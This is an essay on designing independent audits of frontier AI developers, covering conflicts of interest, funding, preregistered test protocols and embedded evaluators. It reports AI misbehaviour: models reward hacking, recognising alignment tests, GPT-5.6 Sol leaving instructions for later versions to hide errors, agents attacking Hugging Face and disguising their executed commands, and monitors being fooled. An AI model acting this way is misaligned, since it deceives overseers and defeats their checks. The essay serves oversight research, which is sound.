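The remaining threat is self-review, in which an evaluator judges work that it helped to design or repair. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring misses some harmful actions, and recommends a second monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The developer builds it, and the same evaluator tests it. If the evaluator wrongly assumes that a model always writes down its harmful plans, it will probably test only cases where the plan appears in the reasoning, and the new monitor will pass. Another evaluator might not make that assumption. The first evaluator also has a reason to want the monitor to pass, since a failure would show that its advice was bad.

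Reporting a fault creates a much smaller conflict of interest than designing the repair. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR could fairly use that result in its Frontier Risk Report because Anthropic, not METR, had built the monitors. If the researcher had then designed replacements for the monitors, someone else should have tested them.

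The same organisation often both advises a developer and audits it. For example, METR was among the outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment and has also evaluated OpenAI's models before release. The conflict of interest affects only those METR verdicts that rely on the experiment.

The best-known warning comes from accounting. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it had created. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other work. A committee of Enron's board found in the Powers report (2002) that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. Andersen was auditing transactions it had helped plan. Koivula and Tlaie conclude from the case that financial dependence undermines oversight,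 but it is at least as much a warning about auditors reviewing their own work.

In 2002 the US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It bars auditors of listed companies from selling the same client certain services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial information systems. Auditors also can't run a client's internal audit. AI developers might be tempted to combine these roles because so few firms have the necessary skills. The Act has a committee of the client's independent directors hire the auditor, though the client still pays. The lead audit partner must rotate off after five years.

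The evidence that consulting generally corrupts audits is less clear than the Enron case suggests. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail. Neither study assigned fees at random, so other differences between companies could explain the results. The argument against self-review doesn't depend on fees, because even an unpaid adviser can overlook problems in work they advised on.

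One remedy is to have separate organisations advise and audit a developer, as Sarbanes–Oxley requires for the services it bars auditors from providing to the companies they audit. An evaluator could still advise one developer and audit another. The auditor would then have no stake in the advice and would examine the resulting fixes afresh. But it would have to negotiate its own access and learn how the system works, which may take longer than the release schedule allows. It may also miss the same problems as the adviser if both use the same benchmarks.

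The other remedy is to separate teams within one organisation, which is faster because the second team can use the existing tools and contracts. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees at Anthropic work separately from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, who can't see their work. That barrier protects confidential information. To prevent self-review, a barrier would also have to stop advisers from choosing the tests, interpreting the results or editing the verdict. Even then, both teams would have the same employer, which would be embarrassed if its advice failed.

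Accenture has a commercial conflict that internal barriers can't remove. Its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models, while another part of the firm promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on the day Anthropic announced the partnership, saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture appears to fail that condition even if it keeps the staff doing each job separate.

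When a release depends on whether a repair works, it is better for separate organisations to advise the developer and audit the repair. If no other organisation has the expertise, a separate team within the same one is acceptable, provided that the report discloses the earlier advice and an outsider repeats some of the tests.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. Traditionally, the plants chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

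About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians also repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants audited under the new system also reduced their pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors.

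The experiment gives good reason to think that auditors' incentives can greatly change their findings, but three things limit how far it applies to AI. First, the new system combined several changes, so the results don't show that central payment would have worked without back-checks. Second, Gujarat's plants had to accept an audit, whereas AI developers can usually refuse access to an evaluator they dislike. Third, many laboratories can measure dust from a chimney, but few can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, so random assignment would have to draw from a short list for each risk.

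The effect may not be the same size in AI evaluation either. Gujarat's auditors wrote reports for a regulator, while many AI evaluators publish under their own names and would lose credibility if someone exposed a false report. Outright falsification is therefore probably rarer in AI, and bias is more likely to enter through judgments such as how much elicitation is enough.

Back-checks may be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the auditor's tests on the same checkpoint, with the same settings. An auditor that knew about the back-check, but not which tests it would cover, would have a reason to be careful with all of them. This works best for tests with clear scoring. Two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is scheming, so a different answer from the second wouldn't show that the first was biased.

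### Who pays, and who should

METR shows that an evaluator can operate without developers' fees. It relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But developers give it large numbers of free tokens. Barnes says in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several also provide free access for research when METR isn't evaluating their models.

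Free credits can make an evaluator dependent on a developer, much as cash can. An evaluator can save cash in case a developer stops hiring it, but it can use credits only on that developer's models and only while the developer honours them. METR has disclosed that free computing power gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Credits for an audit should therefore be a fixed amount that the developer can't withdraw, and the audit report should state their value.

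Donations can also tie evaluators to AI companies. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These connections don't show that any donor has changed a finding, and a donor usually has less direct control than a client. But relying on a few donors makes the whole field vulnerable if one stops giving. Epoch AI, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, lists donations of $70,000 or more in *Funders*, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Such detailed disclosure at least lets readers judge the risk.

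Under their 2026 partnership, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also work with other developers. Its dependence on Anthropic may therefore fall over time.

Apollo generally asks developers to pay fair market value, arguing that a healthy evaluation industry should pay evaluators properly, as established industries do. The strongest practical argument for developers paying is staffing. Barnes says METR has to compete with AI companies for the same researchers, and donations may not grow as fast as salaries. It also seems fair for developers to pay for checking the risks they create. And a fee in a published contract is easier to scrutinise than an evaluator's informal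 need for a developer's goodwill.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers fund evaluations without controlling the money. Each developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, or $10–50 million per company by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Anthropic also favours pooled or government funding in the long term, but says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. Judging by what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend, the proposed contributions may be too small to place evaluators inside every developer.

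A pooled fund would weaken the link between an evaluator's verdict and its next payment. But if contributions were voluntary, developers could stop paying after several harsh reports, and the fund couldn't make a developer give access to the evaluator the fund had chosen. METR takes no fees and still felt the need to protect its relationships with developers, which suggests that control over access can matter as much as control over money.

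Government funding could be steadier, and a legal right of access would remove much of the developer's leverage over evaluators. But government funding would expose them to political pressure, so they would need multi-year budgets and protection from dismissal over an unwelcome finding.

Until a fund exists, a developer can adopt part of this arrangement voluntarily. Its independent directors, rather than the executives responsible for the launch, can choose the auditor. The developer can pay the whole fee and provide all the credits before testing begins. It can then let an outside body pick a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests.

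## Setting the claims, tests and pass marks before testing begins

Even a well-chosen auditor can reach an unreliable verdict if it decides what counts as a pass after seeing the results. Suppose a model fails 3 of 300 tests. The auditor could discard those three tests as badly worded, reclassify the failures as partial refusals, or decide that a 1% failure rate is good enough. Any of these might be reasonable, but by then the auditor knows which choice would please the developer. An audit protocol is a document that settles such questions in advance by fixing the audit's claims, tests, pass marks, access and reporting rules.

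The table gives the testing part of a protocol for an invented audit of safeguards against cyber misuse.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the launch safeguards on, the model gives usable help with fewer than 1% of malicious cyber requests of the listed kinds |
| System | A named checkpoint, system prompt and safeguard configuration, verified before testing and at every call |
| Tools and effort | Up to ten attempts per request, using any published jailbreak and custom software |
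| Scoring rule | A request counts as a failure if any attempt produces usable help, as judged by two graders using written criteria |
| Sample size | 299 requests drawn at random from a private pool |
| Pass mark | No failures |
| Exclusions | Only requests that a panel rejects as harmless or unintelligible before anyone sees the model's answers |
| Departures | A dated log of each change, the reason, who approved it, and the result with and without it |

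### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim. To show what a model can do, evaluators need the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably build. To show that one model outperforms another, they need to give both the same tasks, scoring and budget. To show that safeguards hold, they need to try the strongest attack the relevant adversary could mount.

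A test that supports one claim may not support another. Which claims it supports depends largely on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available. An evaluator who left out that feature to treat all models alike could still compare them fairly, but could not claim to have found the limit of GPT-5.5's abilities.

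OpenAI's guidance doesn't settle how to test claims about a model's tendency to misbehave, which is a serious gap because the four claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI are of this kind. Developers also make claims too broad for any single test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists several types, including claims that safeguards are adequate and claims about remaining risk. A protocol should break these into statements that a test could show to be false, and identify the parts that depend on judgment. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, also tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and acknowledge what they left out.

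### The system and the effort to break it

The protocol should identify the checkpoint precisely enough for the auditor to notice if it is replaced. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) recorded the exact version of each model and used software that checked the version name after every call and stopped if it had changed. An auditor also needs to check the safeguards, since a version name may not reveal how the developer has configured them. A short trial with requests that the safeguards should block might have exposed the configuration fault in AISI's GPT-5.5 retest before the testing period began.

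AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research suggesting that good elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The test protocol for an audit should therefore set the tools, the number of attempts, and the limits on time and tokens to match what the attacker described in the claim would have. When testing GPT-5.5, AISI's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied their jailbreak automatically across conversations. Testing with only hand-typed prompts would have made the safeguards look stronger.

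A fixed token budget can still be too small, as it was in AISI's cyber tests of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% on one set of tests. The protocol should state in advance that the auditor will report the score as a lower bound if performance is still rising at the limit.

Evaluators can't write every prompt beforehand, because they have to learn what works on the model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a sensible compromise in which AISI fixes the rules for elicitation in advance and develops the final prompts later on separate tasks, so that the test itself stays held out.

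### Scoring and exclusions

The scoring rule can change a result substantially, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A protocol should specify which figure the verdict will use, and the auditor can report both.

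The rule must also define what the auditor counts. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that readers can't tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, although users receive responses.

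Excluding test items also requires rules, since some items are broken and others never run properly. Whoever decides that an item is invalid should do so without knowing whether the model passed it. Refusals need particular care, because they count as successes in a test of safeguards but can hide a dangerous ability in a test of capabilities.

Evaluation awareness is harder to handle. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might lead its developer to block its release or remove its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed signs that it recognised an alignment test. If the auditor excluded those samples, the rest would be unrepresentative, and ignoring the signs would make the result look more reassuring than it is. The protocol should require the auditor to report results for all samples and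 separately for those without such signs.

### How many runs a claim needs

The protocol in the table requires 299 requests because of the following calculation. If a model fails 1% of the time, it has a 0.99 chance of getting through one run without a failure, and a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting through n independent runs. The auditor wants this chance to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

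The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 299. A model with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass less than 5% of the time, so a clean result gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The probability that the model is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test, so it need not be 95%.

Lower limits on the failure rate require much larger tests. Kaur calculates that an auditor would need 2,995 clean runs for a limit of 0.1% and about 30,000 for a limit of 0.01%.

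Requiring no failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 runs, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. The auditor could instead allow one failure in 473 runs, which gives the same confidence and raises the second model's chance of passing to 92%. But the auditor must choose between these rules before testing begins. If it starts with 299 runs and extends the test to 473 only after seeing one failure, the probability that a model with a 1% failure rate passes rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Retests after a repair can also raise the chance that a bad model passes, so the protocol must limit their number too.

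The calculation assumes that the auditor draws the requests at random, the system stays the same, the runs are independent, and the graders catch every failure. If graders miss half the failures, a clean result only rules out failure rates above about 2%. Independence often fails because test writers produce many requests from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Suppose the 299 requests come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. By Kaur's approximation, they provide about as much information as 157 independent requests, so a clean result would only rule out failure rates above about 1.9%.

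Even a perfect sample supports claims only about the pool of requests it was drawn from. Suppose the pool contains only English requests, while 5% of real requests are in other languages and the model fails half of those. The model could pass every test and still fail 2.5% of real requests, and testing more English requests wouldn't reveal the problem. The auditor has to show that the pool resembles actual use or limit the claim to what the pool contains.

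The calculation also does not determine whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The pass mark should therefore depend on how much harm one failure could do and how easily someone could try again.

The confidence level is also a choice, and Kaur would base the strength of evidence required on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a regulator might think that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and initially consider the model equally likely to be unsafe or safe. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "safe" means 0.5%, the regulator would need 915 runs without a failure to justify release. If both rates were ten times lower, it would need 9,204. When even the largest affordable test would be too small, Kaur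 recommends saying so and naming the other evidence that supports the claim. That is more honest than reporting only that testers observed no harmful outputs.

### Registering the plan and recording changes

A protocol protects against convenient changes only if others can check when the auditor wrote it. AISI has described a form of preregistration in which its staff document and approve the methods, scoring and draft report before they start work on the model. This also saves time when a launch is close. But the process is internal, so outsiders can't check the plan against the report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that records whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before the evaluation was built.

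An auditor can publish its claims and pass marks without revealing the test questions. It can leave the questions with a trusted third party, or publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. It can also register the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its data, model settings, exclusion rules and thresholds, then tested six models released afterwards, so nobody could have based those choices on how the six models performed.

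Some plans will turn out to be wrong. Under *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, evaluators can revise their plans but should document and justify any departure. Carro and colleagues suggest that clients could write the protocol into evaluation contracts. This seems particularly useful for audits, because a contract could stop either side from quietly changing a pass mark.

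*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a good example of a recorded departure. Gringras registered a study of how different harnesses affect models' scores on safety benchmarks, then realised that one benchmark did not test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as intended. Gringras added a replacement in an addendum to the registration and kept the original benchmark as a comparison. After the main results raised a new question, Gringras designed a further experiment and labelled it exploratory. Readers can see what changed and give the exploratory experiment less weight.

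### Instructing the evaluators

The brief should ask testers to find out how often the model gives usable help, rather than to confirm that the safeguards work. It should also require them to use the full budget even if early attempts find nothing. Otherwise a tester under time pressure may stop once the result looks reassuring.

Testers need technical information from the developer, including how to get the best performance from the model. AISI uses developers' earlier results for calibration, since a large difference from its own results may mean that one side has set up the test badly. But earlier results can bias testers. A tester who hears that the company's own staff found no way past the safeguards in a month may give up after a week. To reduce this bias, the lead auditor can withhold the earlier results until the testers have recorded their own first round. If the comparison then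 reveals a fault in the set-up, the auditor can run another round and report both. Testers don't need to know which result the developer hopes for, although they can often guess.

The developer shouldn't be able to change the brief. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and adjust the scope if new problems emerge, while companies get set opportunities to correct errors and provide context. In practice, the developer could request a change in writing, and the lead auditor would decide and log the reasons. Testers should also need the lead auditor's approval for changes, because a tester who quietly drops a difficult task can distort the result as much as a developer can.

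Graders should not know which model or version they are scoring when the score requires judgment, especially if they are comparing rival models or the same model before and after a repair. A grader who knows that an ambiguous answer comes from the repaired version may interpret it generously. Blinding matters much less when a computer checks for an exact answer, and it is impractical for testers who need to adapt their attacks to a particular system.

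Hiding a model's name may not be enough to prevent bias when the grader is also a language model, because the grader might recognise or prefer a familiar style. The physics study used two automated judges from different companies, but both companies also had models in the test. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample, and to use the same scoring criteria for every model, even when each model needs different prompts to perform well.

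### Evidence from heart trials

Some of the best-known evidence that fixing outcomes in advance matters comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

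All the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had publicly registered their main outcome before publication, so researchers running the earlier trials had more freedom to measure several outcomes and emphasise the most favourable. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. Without registration, those 12 might have been able to report a success.

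Kaplan and Irvin caution that they cannot say registration caused the decline. They studied few trials, and many other things may have changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. They considered whether later trials had used tougher comparisons, but the share that used a placebo was almost the same (60% before and 64% after). Their tables also show that twelve of the later trials began before the 1997 law that created the registry, so registration can't have fixed those trials' outcomes from the start.

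The study is still good evidence that the choice of outcome can turn a null result into an apparent success. Gringras found similar freedom in AI evaluations. If Gringras had scored refusals by keyword instead of using a language model as judge, four of the five exploratory findings would have been new, reversed or overstated. An auditor who wanted a particular answer would often have a defensible way to get it, though this doesn't show that auditors exploit such choices.

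### Fixed tests and open search

The main objection to fixed tests is that they cover only dangers someone has already thought of. A list of tests written a month earlier would probably have missed CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledges in its draft guidance that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. A strict protocol could also stop an auditor from following up something alarming.

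Developers can also tune a model to pass fixed tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets companies keep a commitment in form but not in substance. Auditors can reduce the risk of tuning by telling the developer the claim and the pass mark but not which benchmark or cases they will use. Withholding these details doesn't help with dangers that nobody has foreseen, however.

It is better to divide the audit into two parts. The first uses fixed tests of the stated claims, which the auditor doesn't change in response to findings from the rest of the audit. In the second, experts search freely for anything dangerous, with their own budget and preferably their own staff. AISI already uses both styles in its expert red teaming. Its testers may follow a defined scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how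 far the model can get.

Findings from the open search count towards the verdict, but the report should label them as unplanned because some need more checking than others. If testers can repeat a successful attack, the weakness is real whether or not anyone planned to look for it. An apparent pattern is less reliable because it can arise by chance. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons where there is no real difference, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If a model seems to deceive users more often in Spanish, for example, the auditor should test that on new cases before reporting it as established.

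An open search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than its number of attempts suggests. Kaur counts an expert's campaign of 100 prompts as one trial if each prompt depends on the previous answer. The report should therefore describe who searched, for how long and with what tools, rather than convert the attempts into a failure rate.

An unplanned finding can disprove a claim even when the model has passed the fixed test. If the developer claims that no expert can find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours, and a tester finds one in six hours, the claim is false. But the same jailbreak wouldn't disprove a claim that the model fails on fewer than 1% of ordinary customer requests. The auditor should report that the model met this pass mark, describe the jailbreak too, and leave the consequences for launch to those who decide on release. The next audit can include a fixed test for that kind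 of attack, using new cases.

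## Giving auditors access while the model is still being developed

Most outside evaluators have tested models shortly before launch, when a nearly finished checkpoint is available. But some faults arise earlier, during training or while the developer's own staff are using the model, and a test of the finished version may miss them. An auditor with earlier access can look for these faults, though every result the auditor shares gives the developer another chance to adjust the model to the audit.

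### What an auditor can find at each stage

Testing the final checkpoint gives the best evidence about the product, because the public will use that version with the same safeguards. The main difficulty is time. Some outside evaluators have had more than 20 working days before a release, others less than a week, and others no access at all. An evaluator with a week can run the tests it already has, while one with a month can also write, debug and rerun tests for this particular model. A fixed launch date also leaves little time to fix problems, as AISI found when a configuration fault stopped it from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

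Developers can give evaluators more time by sharing an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. This works well if evaluators use the early version to set up their tests and the final one to reach a verdict. If they see only the early version, their verdict may be about a model the developer has since changed.

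Many specialists, including Apollo's researchers, think that testing just before launch comes too late. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, they argue that evaluators then can't catch scheming as it emerges in training or watch for dangerous uses of the model inside the company. OpenAI has published an example of scheming that emerged in training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If later training had only taught the model to conceal this habit better, a test of the final checkpoint might have found nothing. An auditor with the training records could see when the habit began and what the developer did about it.

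Training records can also show that a later test is less trustworthy than it looks. Anthropic reported that, because of a configuration error, the model's reward depended partly on what it wrote in its private reasoning in 8% of the episodes in one stage of training. Rewarding a model for its reasoning can teach it to write what the grader likes. An auditor who didn't know about the error might put too much weight on finding no sign of deception in the finished model's reasoning.

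Records may be the only way to find out whether a test was really held out. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, made this point in TecnoAndroid about tests of whether a model resists being switched off. He said that only someone who can see the training data and evaluation logs can tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on those tests.

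Apollo Research (2026) cites evaluation awareness as another reason to give evaluators white-box access, which lets them examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. This would help, although nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its internal activity.

Auditors who assess how a developer uses its models internally can find faults that may have little to do with any one checkpoint. A January 2025 post in METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, argued that testing before public release was inadequate because models can be dangerous earlier. The attack on Hugging Face supported that argument, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems after staff mistakenly left test machines connected to the internet. Testers who only send prompts to a model would not discover such a connection.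 They would need to inspect the sandboxes (isolated environments meant to contain AI agents), the agents' passwords and permissions, and the monitoring.

TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers believe outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They might have, but only if they had been examining the right test setup and OpenAI had acted on their warning in time.

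Auditors don't need to wait for a launch to examine internal use. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to examine whole companies at regular intervals. UK AISI suggests testing when a model in training overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, when a developer gives a released model new tools, or when outside research makes it more capable. Testing at these points would catch changes that a single test before launch can't.

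### How quickly results reach the developer

Just before launch, a developer can still patch its safeguards or delay the release, but it usually has no time to retrain the model. Most of what it learns from an audit at that point will therefore affect the next model. During training, the developer can respond to a result by adjusting the data, returning to an earlier checkpoint or altering the rewards, and then see from the next score whether that worked.

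Giving auditors access during development can use up their tests quickly. Suppose an auditor has a private pool of 1,500 malicious requests and uses 299 for each test, as in the sample protocol, which is enough for five tests with fresh requests. If it tests a checkpoint every month and gives the developer the requests the model failed on each time, it will have too few left to test a final checkpoint in the sixth month. Reporting only the scores would let the auditor reuse the requests, but the developer could still use the scores to choose between versions.

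Changes to internal safeguards can happen even faster, because the developer doesn't have to retrain anything. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood were testing it in the summer of 2026. CNA reported that the evaluators therefore assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, when they began. Fixing a date makes the verdict clear, but the verdict soon describes a system the company no longer uses.

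An auditor can avoid much of the problem by reading records during training and saving its held-out tests for the final checkpoint. Examining training data, rewards and earlier test results doesn't reveal any of its test questions to the developer. The developer may improve its practices in response to the auditor's findings, but it can't change the training it has already done.

However, the records may be incomplete or false. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. An auditor should therefore compare important records with another source, such as network logs.

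### Keeping test content private

An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the test questions there, where the developer could read them and might later train on them by accident. The developer worries that evaluators will leak details of the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that external evaluation can't work well without mutual privacy, their term for protecting both sides.

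The simplest protection is an agreement that the developer won't log the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. This takes little effort, but the evaluator usually has to trust the developer that logging is off. Developers also have a good reason to keep logs, because logs can show that someone has stolen an evaluator's access key. As a compromise, a security team with no role in training could hold the logs, restrict who reads them and delete them after an agreed period. The agreement should also cover automated monitors, which may flag a test prompt and copy it into a report for engineers.

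A secure test environment requires less trust between the developer and the evaluator. The developer loads the model into a protected system, the evaluator loads the tests, and neither can inspect what the other has loaded. The system releases only the results both have agreed to share. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to study models' internal workings, and that remote evaluation needs safeguards for both evaluators and model data. Building such a system takes work, and a developer may hesitate to put its most valuable files on machines it doesn't fully control.

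Evaluators can also do their early work on a substitute, such as an older model or one they can run on their own computers. They can debug their software, train their graders and discard badly worded questions before they send any prompts to the developer's new model. But a substitute may be weaker or respond to different attacks, so evaluators still need some practice time with the new model.

An auditor could keep held-out test questions from colleagues who advise the developer by using access restrictions that evaluators already impose for developers' benefit. METR (2026) lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model see its answers. For each evaluation, it makes a private copy of its software that only people working on the project can open.

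Auditors have more difficulty keeping their tests private when they work at the developer's offices. CNA reported that in the summer pilot at OpenAI, staff accompanied the two evaluators, who used company devices that never left the building. Reuters reported that later negotiations included a proposal for employees to observe outside teams as they worked. These measures protect trade secrets, but they also let the developer watch an auditor prepare its tests.

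The safest solution is never to give the held-out questions to the auditors working inside the company. They can examine records and systems while their colleagues elsewhere write the final tests and run them without showing the developer the content. METR already keeps its other staff from seeing the work of its team at Anthropic. For held-out tests, it would also need to keep that team from seeing the questions its other staff write.

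### Designing an embedded assessment

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access to internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, sets out seven choices that developers and evaluators have to make.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that auditors start by examining how developers monitor and restrict internal AI agents, and whether models remain aligned throughout development. They chose these areas because the risks are high, pilots have shown that some of the work is feasible, and outsiders can't judge them properly through remote access to a model. They would later add other subjects, including the security of model weights.

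Evaluators also need to know what information they can gather. The paper recommends giving them the same access to systems, documents and people as senior alignment researchers or employees who assess similar risks. If evaluators ask for more, the developer should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. The burden should be on the developer because evaluators often can't explain exactly why they need a document they haven't seen.

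METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, shows the value of access to the actual systems. METR found a flaw in the company's monitoring that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of how Anthropic's systems worked. A developer could build a copy of its systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would have to check that the copy matched the original, which changes constantly.

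The next two choices are how long an assessment lasts and when it takes place. It could have a fixed end date, continue until the evaluators finish, or never stop. It could happen when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after an incident, or without warning. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. For companies that aren't ready for it, regular reviews without a fixed end date would be an interim measure.

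The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports the case against rigid deadlines. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and spent roughly $400,000 in API credits on AI analysis. Even then, they couldn't question the model involved. An evaluator already working at the company might have had the necessary permissions and known where to look.

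The paper recommends that developers and evaluators agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before work starts, and it calls for detailed public reports at least every quarter. A named senior employee should be responsible for the developer's response. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to government if the company fails to deal with them.

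Developers understandably worry that evaluators may overhear secrets unrelated to their work, and that employees will have to spend time vetting and helping them. Charnock and colleagues suggest physical separation from unrelated projects, restrictions on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. They also argue that working on site can be more secure than remote access, which exposes credentials to the internet. METR's experience lends this some support. It disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

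According to Reuters, developers have considered preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would limit leaks with little downside if it covered only individuals, but applying it to whole organisations could do more harm than good because each evaluator would become more dependent on a single developer. It would also undermine an argument Apollo Research makes for outside assessment of training runs, that one organisation can build up expertise in scheming and use it across several companies.

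### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced embedded programmes in autumn 2026, but on very different terms. The clearest comparison is between METR's work at Anthropic, announced in October, and Apollo's at OpenAI, announced in November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models work against their developers |
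| Team and length | Six people, under an ongoing commitment | Six people for four months |
| Staff contact | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague | Employees approved by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest others |
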